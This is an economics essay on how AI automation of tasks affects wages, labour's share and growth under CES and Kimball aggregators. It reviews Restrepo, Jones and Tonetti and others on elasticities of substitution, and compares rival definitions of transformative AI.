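The model omits two things, which makes its wage predictions more favourable to workers. The first is any input in fixed supply. Trammell and Korinek add land, with a constant share of income, to an economy where capital and labour combine under CES. More machines then make labour relatively scarce, which raises wages, but they also crowd the land, which lowers what everyone produces. If all technical progress goes into machines, wages rise only if σ is below 1 divided by land's share. If that share is 5 percent, σ must be below 20, which is a weak requirement.

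Trammell and Korinek's condition becomes stricter if the crowded input has a larger exponent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that labour's share falls if σ between AI and labour is above 1, but wages fall only if σ is above about 3. The wage threshold has the same form as Trammell and Korinek's condition, with an exponent of 0.33 in place of land's 5 percent. Between the two thresholds, AI raises wages but lowers labour's share.

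A choke price removes the first of land's two effects, because scarcity eventually stops raising the price of manual work. In the running example, with nine tenths of tasks automated and a 5 percent resource share, the wage peaks at about 48 and then falls to 43 by the time output levels off.

The second omission is tools. A worker on a manual task in this model uses no capital, whereas a real electrician has a van and instruments. Trammell considers an economy that can make the same output either with robots alone or with people using equipment. Better robots draw capital away from the equipment until both uses earn the same return, which leaves people with worse tools. If equipment earns a third of income in the second sector, making robots four times as productive halves the wage. Wages then rise only if labour's own productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots'.

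### Restrepo's model

Restrepo reaches the vanishing labour share by another route, in which machines could do every job and the question is which ones they take. The amount of each kind of work ω is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L(ω) is human labour, Q(ω) is the computing power assigned to that work, and α(ω) is the computing power needed to do what one person does. The model's two premises are that α(ω) eventually becomes finite for all work, which is Restrepo's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that total computing power, Q, grows without bound. For physical work, "computing power" includes the energy and machinery that a computer would control.

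Work is a bottleneck if unbounded growth in output requires either its amount or its value per unit to grow without limit. All other work is supplementary. Machines end up doing at least part of every bottleneck job. If people alone did one of these jobs, its amount would be bounded, so the value of another unit would keep rising. The cost of having a computer do that unit is α(ω) times the price of computing power, which stops rising once AGI is developed, so the value eventually exceeds the cost.

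Once that has happened everywhere, an additional worker simply frees the computing power that would have done the same job. Labour and computing power become interchangeable at a fixed rate, and output converges to

Y = A · (Q + Σ CEU(s) · H(s)) + N.

A is the output that one more unit of computing power adds. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s), their "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power needed to replace one of them in the most demanding work they can do. The sum covers people whose most demanding work computers also do. N is the contribution of everyone else, who may do supplementary work that computers do not do. Even a Cobb-Douglas economy, in which capital and labour are multiplied together, becomes one in which they are added.

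People in the first group earn A × CEU(s). If replacing a nurse takes 50 units of computing power and each unit adds 2 to output, the nurse earns 100, however rich the economy becomes. People in the second group earn less than A × CEU(s), since otherwise it would be profitable to replace them. They keep their tasks because they cost less than the computing power that would replace them, so their wages can't keep growing either.

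The running example has the same form in the long run, with 0.444K as the machines' part and 81L as N. A unit of capital earns 0.444, so a machine that needs more than 182 units of capital to replace one worker costs more than the worker's wage of 81. With nine tenths of tasks automated, people would permanently keep the remaining tenth if machines could do those tasks only at that higher cost, just as they would if machines could not do them at all.

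Restrepo shows that labour's share of income can be no larger than human brains' share of total computing power, and estimates that one person performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. Labour's share would be negligible if computers eventually performed 10^54 operations a second, but that would be far in the future. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers now perform about 10^21. Eight billion people, at the lower figure of 10^15 each, perform 8 × 10^24, so the computers' total would have to grow 8,000-fold to match human brains on this measure.

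### Whether workers gain

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. The proof uses a thought experiment in which a small group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces as people did before. Under constant returns, they would produce output equal to their old wages, while the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages. If their current wages were lower, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that is already efficient.

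Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their published *Discussion* of the paper, object that its comparison starts from an economy with no automation, so going from today's partial automation to full automation could still hurt workers. This happens in the running example, where the wage is 1 before any machines, 81 with nine tenths of tasks automated and plentiful capital, and 1 again when machines do everything. Restrepo's guarantee holds throughout, but workers still lose about 99 percent of their pay in the last step.

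The path of wages also depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce throughout, Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly, though people with a particular skill go through spells of falling pay while machines take over one of their tasks. If software is the constraint, pay moves in jumps. People whose work can't yet be automated earn a scarcity premium, and they lose it abruptly when the last of their tasks becomes automatable. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because automating some jobs requires better software and automating others requires cheaper computing.

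They also doubt that workers would still be paid what they add to output if AI's owners held most of the income and the political power that comes with it. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land.

### Bottlenecks that do not stop growth

Under CES with σ = 2, every task is a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, although none is essential and output has no ceiling. The difference between bottleneck and essential tasks doesn't matter in the end in Restrepo's model, because machines take over all bottleneck work. It matters a great deal if some work cannot be automated, because knowing that the work is a bottleneck doesn't settle whether output is capped or whether workers keep an appreciable share of it.

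Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people do without effort, are harder for machines than mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and lets α be infinite for some physical bottlenecks. Bara concludes that labour can keep a positive share of income permanently.

The proof assumes that cognitive and physical work combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so labour's share equals the exponent on physical work regardless of computing power. A remark extends the result to CES if the ratio of physical to cognitive work stabilises. With a fixed workforce and ever more computing power, that ratio approaches zero, and labour's share approaches either 100 percent or zero unless the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1.

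The conclusion also does not follow from the fact that the physical tasks are bottlenecks. The table lists what happens when people permanently keep certain tasks and capital grows without limit.

| Aggregator and manual share | Is each manual task a bottleneck? | Are the manual tasks essential as a set? | Output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 0.6, any share | yes | yes | capped | approaches 100% |
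| CES, σ = 1, one tenth | yes | yes | unbounded | stays at 10% |
| CES, σ = 2, any share | yes | no | unbounded | approaches 0 |
| Running example, one tenth | no | no | unbounded | approaches 0 |
| Running example, one fifth | no | yes | capped | approaches 100% |

The third row shows that keeping a bottleneck task is not enough to protect labour's share, and the last row shows that it is not necessary. If people keep a fifth of the tasks in the running example, each of those tasks is supplementary by itself, but together they cap output, and people receive almost all of it. Labour's share depends on whether the automated tasks, taken together, can sustain growth without the manual ones.

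Bara also considers a world in which computing power stops growing. Labour's share is then positive, but this has little to do with physical work. In the running example, if capital stopped growing at 9,000 units per worker, labour would keep its 2 percent share permanently, even though no task is a bottleneck.

If physical work can be automated, but only with vast computing power, the protection it gives workers is temporary. In Bara's illustration, cognitive and physical work have equal weight, physical work takes ten million times as much computing power to automate, and computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years, and labour's share drops to a half. After about 92 years they can do the physical work as well, and labour's share falls to zero.

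Some tasks other than physical ones may also stay human. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) responds to Restrepo by arguing that people will be needed to verify AI agents' work, because agents working without enough human checking would produce counterfeit value that reduces the capital stock. Thompson and colleagues mention professional athletes, whose audiences pay to watch human struggle. The two cases probably differ in whether they limit growth. An economy could grow a thousandfold with the same number of football matches, and the matches' share of income would shrink even if players' pay rose. But if every additional unit of machine output needs its own human check, the amount of checking people can do limits output, and the checkers end up with most of the income.

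Thompson and colleagues use a Kimball aggregator to argue that growth does not require machines to do every task. In their version, Υ(0) = 0, Υ(1) = 1 and the slope at zero is finite, and they sum the terms for all tasks instead of averaging them as the usual definition does. Any single task done in the amount Y is then enough to produce output Y, so automating one task makes output unbounded. Assuming that one task is enough is far stronger than assuming a finite slope. In the running example with 100 tasks, the slope at zero is also finite, but output is unbounded only if machines do at least 84 of them. The finite slope instead keeps wages from rising forever. If one task grows without limit and people do fixed amounts of all the others, the wage levels off at Υ′(0)/Υ′(1).

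## What measured elasticities can and cannot show

The threshold share in the running example comes from the shape of its function Υ, which is only an illustration. To find out whether an actual economy has a threshold, economists would have to infer Υ from how prices, quantities and incomes have moved together. The evidence they have mostly suggests that tasks are gross complements today, but it is much harder to learn from it whether they would remain so once human work had become very scarce relative to output.

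### Weak links in the American record

Jones and Tonetti fitted a CES task model to American data on private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017. They revised the paper several times during 2026, and the numbers here come from the March draft unless otherwise dated.

Official statistics cover output, inputs and income shares, but not how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. The 81 percent is close to the running example's threshold of 83 percent only by coincidence.

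Jones and Tonetti assume that the elasticity σ is 0.3 and work out what must then have driven growth. In private business, the effectiveness of labour in the CES formula grew 2.3 percent a year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points. The combined contribution of people getting better at their tasks and of progress that helps people and machines alike must therefore have been slightly negative. Yet overall productivity grew 1.2 percent a year, so machines must have improved much faster than people. Since capital earned only about 35 percent of income, machines' improvement rate had to exceed people's by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. In the other sectors, this minimum ranges from 3.2 to 9.5 points.

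These results are sensitive to both assumptions. With σ at 0.5, the gap in private business rises to 6.2 points, and freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 134 percent of later productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap shrinks to 0.1 points. The data therefore support a large lead for machines only if ChatGPT's estimate of past automation is roughly right.

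The elasticity also affects whether growth explodes in the simulations. In the main case, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth explodes if a measure of feedback exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti approximate this measure as

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%,

where x is the automation rate, 0.5 percent is the assumed yearly improvement in people's work and 3 percent is the growth rate of output. With x at 1.7 percent, the measure is 0.98 at σ = 0.3 and 1.3 at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides from January, used 0.5 and found that growth eventually explodes. In the March draft the same case settles, very slowly, at 19 percent a year.

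Their forecasts for the next few decades have changed less. The table compares simulations that continue the historical pattern of automation, including one from the slides of a talk Jones gave in May.

| Version | σ | Machines' minimum lead in private business | Output in 2060, compared with steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January slides | 0.5 | 6.2 points a year | 19 percent higher |
| March draft | 0.3 | 3.6 points a year | 13 percent higher |
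| May slides | not given | not given | 15 percent higher |

In the March version, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. A second simulation lets machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, a figure that rises to 13 percent in the May slides. In the March version of this simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

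Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines never take over the last 3 percent of tasks. Growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. This slowdown follows from using CES with σ below 1. With the running example's aggregator and the simulation's saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation rate of 5 percent, an economy with 97 percent of its tasks automated could grow about 12 percent a year from capital accumulation alone. We cannot tell from historical data which of these outcomes to expect. Even within the CES model, full and incomplete automation produce almost the same path for 75 years if automation continues at its historical pace.

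### What computers earn

Jones also uses history to argue more broadly for weak links. American income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the introduction of electric light, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which matrices to invert, even though computers can invert them almost instantly.

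A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose tasks that make up a share s of all costs become available in unlimited amounts, and the amounts of all other tasks stay the same. Under CES with σ below 1, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table applies this formula, from Jones and Tonetti, to software and to cognitive work. They assume that cognitive work is half of what labour does, or about a third of the economy.

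| Tasks in unlimited supply | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of GDP | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 19% | 50% | 238% |

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports a more pessimistic version in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. The formula gives this result at σ = 0.2.

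The formula leaves displaced workers idle, so it understates the possible gains. If everyone who did cognitive work could move to the remaining human tasks and was equally good at them, the labour on those tasks would double, and the gain at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19 percent to 48 percent.

The best direct evidence for σ below 1 is the fall in computers' share of income. Jones and Tonetti report that this share in private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, although computing power kept growing enormously. If computing were a gross substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen. The fall is stronger evidence because firms also gave computers more tasks over this period, which by itself would have raised the share.

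The evidence from computers is about tasks that became abundant. Under a Kimball aggregator, it suggests that even unlimited amounts of what computers already do would add only a limited amount to output. That is evidence against the possibility that automating any share of tasks above zero is enough for unbounded output. It does not show how much an economy loses when human tasks become extremely scarce, which is the other half of the threshold calculation.

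### Factors, tasks and goods

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution are for capital and labour as a whole. In a survey of these estimates, Gechert and colleagues (2022) report a published average of about 0.9, but argue for a mean of 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and choices of method. Jones and Tonetti cite this survey and two more recent papers that find elasticities of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5.

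The elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms buy less of the tasks that people do, which is substitution between tasks. They may also hand some of those tasks to machines. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour can include both responses, so Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper bound on σ.

This reasoning is correct under CES, but not under a Kimball aggregator, where automated and manual tasks can have different elasticities. Let ε be the elasticity between capital and labour while the automated share stays fixed. For a Kimball aggregator,

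1/ε = (labour's share of income)/σ(automated) + (capital's share of income)/σ(manual).

Labour's share is the weight on the elasticity of the automated tasks. When labour earns most of the income, replacing one percent of labour takes a much larger percentage rise in capital, so most of the adjustment occurs in those tasks. If labour earns 65 percent of income, a measured ε of 0.6 is equally consistent with either σ = 0.6 for every task, or σ = 0.45 for automated tasks and about 1.6 for manual ones. In the second case, manual tasks are already gross substitutes, although measurements of capital and labour would show gross complements.

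Elasticities between goods are different again. A carmaker cannot replace missing tyres with extra windscreens, but its customers can buy fewer cars and take more trains. In a benchmark model widely used among economists, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) set the elasticity at 0.9 between the industries that consumers buy from, 0.5 between the materials an industry buys and its capital and labour, and 0.001 between different materials. How easily an economy can manage with less of a human task therefore depends on whether the task is an essential input to a product or part of a product that consumers can replace.

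### Task mixes that nobody has observed

Even a perfect measurement of ε applies only to the mix of tasks at which it was taken. The table shows ε in two economies with the running example's aggregator. In the economy with 70 percent of tasks automated, output can never exceed 21 times what people could produce alone, while in the one with 90 percent automated it has no limit.

| Capital per unit of labour | ε with 70 percent automated | ε with 90 percent automated |
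|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 2.8 |

At ten units of capital, the economy that can grow without limit has the slightly lower elasticity. By 100 units, the two economies are easy to tell apart. An economist at ten units would need to know how ε changes as capital accumulates, and cannot learn that from a single estimate, however precise.

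Extrapolation can also make growth look too easy. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much output would rise if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 1,000. Barnett used a language model to classify tasks and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely. Fitting a CES function to American data since 2008 then gave an elasticity of about 12 between remote and in-person work. Most of the variation in those data came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of workers moved online. Rounding the elasticity to 10 implies that output rises about 300-fold, while a pessimistic value of 0.5 implies a rise of only 1.5- to 3-fold, depending on how far displaced workers can move to other tasks.

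A reply to Barnett objected to both the measurement and the extrapolation. The tasks that moved online in the pandemic were probably the easiest to move, and government spending supported output at the same time. An accountant who works from home is still doing accounting. The episode therefore shows that people could do many tasks in a different place, which is weak evidence that more accounting can replace bricklaying.

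The reply's theoretical argument uses an economy with two kinds of firm, accountants and bricklayers. Consumers switch easily between what the two kinds sell, but neither kind can easily replace in-person work with remote work. At first the elasticity for the whole economy is about 10, as Barnett assumed. As remote work becomes abundant, consumers exhaust the easy switching between firms, the elasticity falls below 1, and output levels off at 2.3 times its starting level instead of 300 times. In the Kimball economy with 90 percent automated, the elasticity starts low and rises. In both economies, a forecast based on the initial elasticity is wrong by orders of magnitude.

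Simulation models usually keep the elasticity constant because a function with one parameter is easy to solve and explain. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that links spending on computing to automation and growth. Anyone can run it online and choose how strongly human and AI inputs complement each other. The paper acknowledges that the model allows only limited flexibility in how tasks, capital and fixed resources substitute for one another, that real tasks may combine in more complicated ways, and that new tasks may appear. Trying several values of a constant elasticity shows how much a forecast depends on it, but cannot represent an economy whose elasticity starts at 0.6 and later passes 1.

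### Coding and software releases

According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. One would expect this if coding is a gross complement to the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing code, and finding users.

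The numbers do not determine the elasticity σ, however. Suppose coding rose by the full 180 percent, the other tasks stayed the same, and releases are a fair measure of output. A 30 percent rise in releases then implies σ = 0.3 if coding was half of the cost of making software, but σ = 1 if it was a quarter. Estimating σ would require knowing that cost share and how much of the other work people did. If downloads are a better measure of output than releases, σ would be lower.

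The measured elasticities also do not determine the limit. In this calculation, the amount of other work relative to releases falls only to 77 percent of its earlier level. Several of the Kimball aggregators considered earlier were identical as long as each task stayed between half and twice its ordinary amount, yet they implied completely different thresholds. The software industry has barely left that range, and it has had little time to adjust. Teams that designed their reviews for human programmers may reorganise them or let AI do some of the reviewing, either of which would allow more releases for the same amount of human work.

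### Evidence that would bear on the limit

The most useful evidence would come from human tasks that have become very scarce relative to output. In the running example, spending on a task peaks when its relative quantity is a fifth of the ordinary level. A researcher could look for this peak by tracking a task's price, quantity and share of spending over several decades. If spending kept rising as the task became scarcer, that would favour the CES account, though spending could still fall at levels of scarcity not yet observed.

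Mending clothes is a possible example of such a turn. Shirts were still repaired by hand, but machines made new ones so cheap by comparison that most people in rich countries stopped having theirs repaired. Threshing grain is different, because combine harvesters do it now and the economy needs it as much as ever. Of the two, only mending shows that abundant machine output can make up for scarce human work.

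The data in Jones and Tonetti cannot include tasks that the economy no longer needs, such as mending. Their instructions to ChatGPT ask for tasks that are essential to the industry and that existed in 1950 as well as today. This restriction is sensible for measuring automation, because we can only tell whether a machine has taken over a task if the task exists at both dates.

A long list of abandoned tasks would still be imperfect evidence. People presumably give up the most dispensable tasks first, so the remaining tasks may be harder to give up. And even if people can do without any one of several tasks, they may not be able to do without all of them, as in the hospital example.

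Long-run responses would be more informative than short-run ones. A bakery that loses its decorators for a week sells fewer cakes, while one that expects to be without them for ten years develops plain recipes. Comparing towns where wages have differed for decades should therefore give a higher elasticity than comparing one year with the next. But over ten years a bakery could also buy a decorating machine, so researchers would have to separate firms that automated a task from firms that reduced their need for it. National data on capital and labour do not record this difference.

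### Will human tasks keep limiting growth?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. The aggregator is part of that disagreement, along with how quickly firms would adopt such AI.

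People who expect human tasks to keep limiting growth can point to the long record of 2 percent growth and to work that seems hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti list helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Conversable Economist adds organisational and political change, which may be slow whatever AI can do. The historical record is weaker evidence about the limit than about the next few decades, since an economy below its threshold share could show steady growth under either aggregator. But in the May talk, Jones expected AI to change the world much more in thirty years than the internet did, and said that growth could explode, but slowly.

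One group of critics accepts that scarce tasks limit output but expects machines to take them over soon. Bayesian Investor, a blog whose author heard Jones speak in 2026, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The author expects robots to match typical workers at general labour by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Energy and other constraints would still limit growth, but most would not involve people. The post also says that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, are too old to show the effect of general-purpose AI. This criticism is fair because the automation rate in their main simulation comes from those data. In November 2026 METR, which tests AI models, reported that public models could complete new, harder tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. But those are largely software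 tasks, and the forecast depends on robots making the same progress.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises how innovation works in Jones and Tonetti's model. In it, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks, where an improvement is worth most. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investment could expand, and it assumes that better machines never help a person doing a manual task. Changing any of these features could speed up growth, but Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

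*Data-Driven Automation* presents a different model, in which complementarity helps remove the bottlenecks. AI learns a task from data, which the economy produces whenever people or machines do the task. When tasks are gross complements, buyers keep wanting the hard ones even as the easy ones become cheap, so people keep doing a lot of hard work and producing the data needed to automate it. If tasks were easy to substitute, buyers would switch to whatever machines already did well, and the hard tasks might never produce enough data for automation. The highest σ at which machines are sure to end up with practically all tasks is 1/η, where η measures how strongly additional data raise machines' productivity. If η is 0.5, for example, σ can be as high as 2.

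If what AI learns from one task helps with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks, automation becomes complete in the long run whatever the value of σ, though this can take a very long time. With a fixed capital stock, the human share of tasks declines as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for instance, it would halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. People keep the last tasks because the computing needed to replace them costs more than their wages. Once the economy can also accumulate capital, growth explodes in finite time even if tasks are strong complements.

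In this model, people keep doing a task only as long as they do it more cheaply than machines. The model therefore fits rewiring a building, where machines could learn from every job, much better than it fits professional sport or decisions that the law reserves for people.

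## What counts as transformative AI if some tasks stay human

Forecasters often ask when "transformative AI" (TAI) will arrive, roughly meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some definitions require machines that can do every task, and others only require a large enough change in the economy. If tasks combine under CES with σ below 1, growth from capital alone always stops unless machines do every task, so AI that meets one kind of definition usually meets the other. Under a Kimball aggregator, AI can meet the second kind without meeting the first, because growth may sustain itself while people still do a tenth of the tasks.

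### The rival definitions

The best-known definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined TAI as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

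- AI can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI-centred technology drives the transition itself.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" (TAI) to be a broad term, and wrote that TAI might lack many human abilities. But the change it brings has to be enormous. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller.

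Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, define TAI by what machines can do. It must allow "unaided machines to perform every economically valuable task better than humans", so using it everywhere would fully automate human labour. They quote Karnofsky's definition in support, but he wanted a term less restrictive than artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their own definition requires somewhat more than AGI.

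In the 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek define AI as transformative if it makes capital a "close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own". The abstract of the version published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026 describes systems that can automate "essentially all work", so a small share of work could stay human.

In the 2023 version, Trammell and Korinek defined transformative AI by its outcomes. For about two centuries, output per person in industrial countries has grown at a fairly steady rate, and labour's share of income has also been fairly steady. Economists call these patterns the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor. AI is transformative in the 2023 sense if it ends either pattern.

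A simpler test is a fixed growth rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021) calls growth explosive if gross world product rises by more than 30 percent a year. That threshold is also a convenient test for TAI, although Davidson was not defining TAI.

### Five economies, six tests

The table below applies these definitions to economies from earlier sections. Both Kimball economies use the running example, and the CES economy has σ = 0.6. Each economy saves 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and starts with one unit of capital per worker. Manual tasks are those that machines cannot do. In the fourth economy, machines do all the research, but people still limit production. The result there depends on λ/β, which measures how well research keeps producing improvements.

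| Test | Kimball, 90% automated | Kimball, 85% automated | CES, 90% automated | Research automated, production manual | Everything automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every valuable task | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Machines can do every essential task | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Capital drives growth on its own | yes | no | no | if λ/β is at least 1 | yes |
| Change like the Industrial Revolution | yes | depends on the starting point | depends on the starting point | if research pays off well | yes |
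| Break in steady growth or labour's share | yes | yes | yes | yes, at least for a time | yes |
| Growth above 30% a year | no | no | no | if λ/β is above 1 | no |

The second test comes from *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026). They repeat the requirement that machines do every valuable task, but they also describe TAI as able to automate all "essential" tasks. They distinguish three stages, of which only the third counts as TAI: AI as a tool, full automation of some essential tasks, and full automation of all of them.

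Under CES with σ below 1, every task is essential, so "valuable" and "essential" are equivalent. In the running example, the tasks people keep are not essential as a set if they make up at most a sixth of all tasks. An economy with 90 percent of its tasks automated therefore passes the essential-task test but fails the valuable-task test.

Passing the essential-task test does not guarantee growth. With 85 percent of tasks automated and a saving rate of 20 percent, output levels off at 245 L, where L is what people would produce if they did every task. At that point the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is about 1.3, so the two are gross substitutes even though growth has stopped. Growiec and Prettner similarly note that in CES models the elasticity needed for growth from capital alone may lie anywhere above 1, depending on the other parameters, and that perfect substitution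 is not necessary. By their account, growth can therefore take off before machines meet their definition of TAI.

The result of the Industrial Revolution test depends on the share of tasks already automated. At 20 percent saving, the CES economy with 90 percent of its tasks automated ends up at 172 L, a 37-fold gain if half its tasks were automated at the start. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies income by about 20 over 150 years. But if machines already did 81 percent of tasks, ChatGPT's estimate for American private business in Jones and Tonetti's work, the gain would be only 4.4-fold. The Kimball economy with 85 percent of its tasks automated gains 55-fold from the first starting point and 3.8-fold from the second.

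Karnofsky's wage test is also sensitive to the share of tasks already automated. Raising that share from 50 to 90 percent automates 80 percent of the tasks that people still did, well above half, while raising it from 81 to 90 percent automates 47 percent of them, just under half.

The 2023 test is the easiest, since every economy in the table passes it. It also counts changes that few people would call transformative. An early version of Trammell and Korinek's review lists the ways AI might change the growth regime, including a fall in the growth rate, possibly to below zero. The CES economy passes because it grows at double-digit rates for about two decades, during which labour's share falls to a tenth. Labour's share eventually recovers to about two thirds, close to its level in rich countries today.

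The 30 percent growth test is the hardest to pass. With a saving rate of 20 percent, even the economy that automates everything grows at only 15 percent a year in the long run, though it would pass if machines were more productive or households saved more. The fully automated economy can therefore fail a growth test while meeting the most demanding definition of capability, and an economy with automated research and high returns can pass the growth test without meeting that definition.

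### One AI system in different economies

Suppose a company releases AI that lets machines do nine tenths of all tasks. Capital sustains growth of 3.9 percent a year forever if the economy has the running example's aggregator, but growth stops if it has the CES aggregator. The AI is the same in both cases, so whether it is transformative under Trammell and Korinek's definition depends partly on the economy that uses it.

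The saving rate also matters. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the Kimball economy needs to save just over 11 percent of output to keep growing, but with 85 percent automated it needs to save about 43 percent. The same software could therefore sustain growth in a country that saves a lot but not in one that saves less. Which tasks the AI leaves to people matters too, because an economy can do without some tasks much more easily than others.

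Full automation is sufficient for self-sustaining growth under all these aggregators, as long as saving outpaces depreciation. It isn't necessary, as the Kimball economy with 90 percent of tasks automated shows. Full automation requires machines to be used for every task, while Growiec and Prettner's definition concerns what machines could do "if implemented". A society may decide not to implement all of it. In the "bout of automation" in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, people keep a tail of tasks, for example for legal or cultural reasons. Suppose machines can do every task, but the law reserves a tenth of them for people. AI then meets the capability definition, but a CES economy that uses it still has a ceiling of 316 L.

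The capability definition also leaves out cost. A machine could do every job better than a person but be so expensive that few firms would buy one. Even an economy that automated every task would stop growing if machines cost too much. Karnofsky's wage test avoids this by requiring AI to cost about as much as the people it replaces.

Trammell and Korinek give a reason to think cost matters less in the long run. In a model where general productivity keeps rising, so do wages, and eventually even expensive robots become worth building. This happens once capital per worker exceeds

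(1/θ) · α/(1 − α),

where 1/θ is the capital needed to replace one worker and α is the share of income that equipment earns. If equipment earns a third of income and replacing a worker takes 100 units of capital, firms start building robots at 50 units of capital per worker. The argument needs wages to keep rising. With nine tenths of tasks automated in the running example, wages level off unless productivity improves, so a sufficiently expensive robot never pays for itself. The economy grows without it anyway.

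### The case for the strict definition

The best reason to require that transformative AI (TAI) be able to do every task is that researchers can apply the test without knowing the aggregator. They can give a machine a task and see whether it performs as well as a person. They cannot test Υ this way, because the threshold share depends on mixes of tasks that no economy has reached. If TAI instead means AI that lets capital drive growth on its own, economists might disagree for decades about whether it had arrived.

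A capability test can also give earlier warning than a test of outcomes. Trammell and Korinek observe that if growth takes off because AI automates research, the change may be nearly discontinuous, with little sign beforehand in economic statistics. A government that waited for growth or labour's share of income to change before responding could be too late.

If tasks are gross complements under CES, the strict definition also correctly separates economies whose growth stops from those whose growth continues. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, models a task with two complementary sub-tasks. If machines can do only one of them, growth from better machines eventually stops and labour's share rises towards 100 percent, as in the capped CES economy. If machines can do both, growth continues and labour's share falls towards zero. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly reason that automating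 the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so they find it hard to construct a scenario with full automation and no explosive growth.

If people keep a fifth of the tasks in the running example, output has a ceiling even though no single one of those tasks is essential. The Kimball aggregator is therefore an exception to Growiec's conclusion that growth stagnates only if there is always some essential task, complementary to all the others, that machines cannot fully take over.

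Growiec's main illustration may also support the other side. Kodak employed more than 145,000 people at its peak and automated gradually. Instagram, founded with a team of fifteen, let people share pictures with no human work by the provider. But much of Kodak's work, such as developing film, became unnecessary rather than being taken over by machines that did the same thing. Under a Kimball aggregator, an economy gets by with less of a human task in this way.

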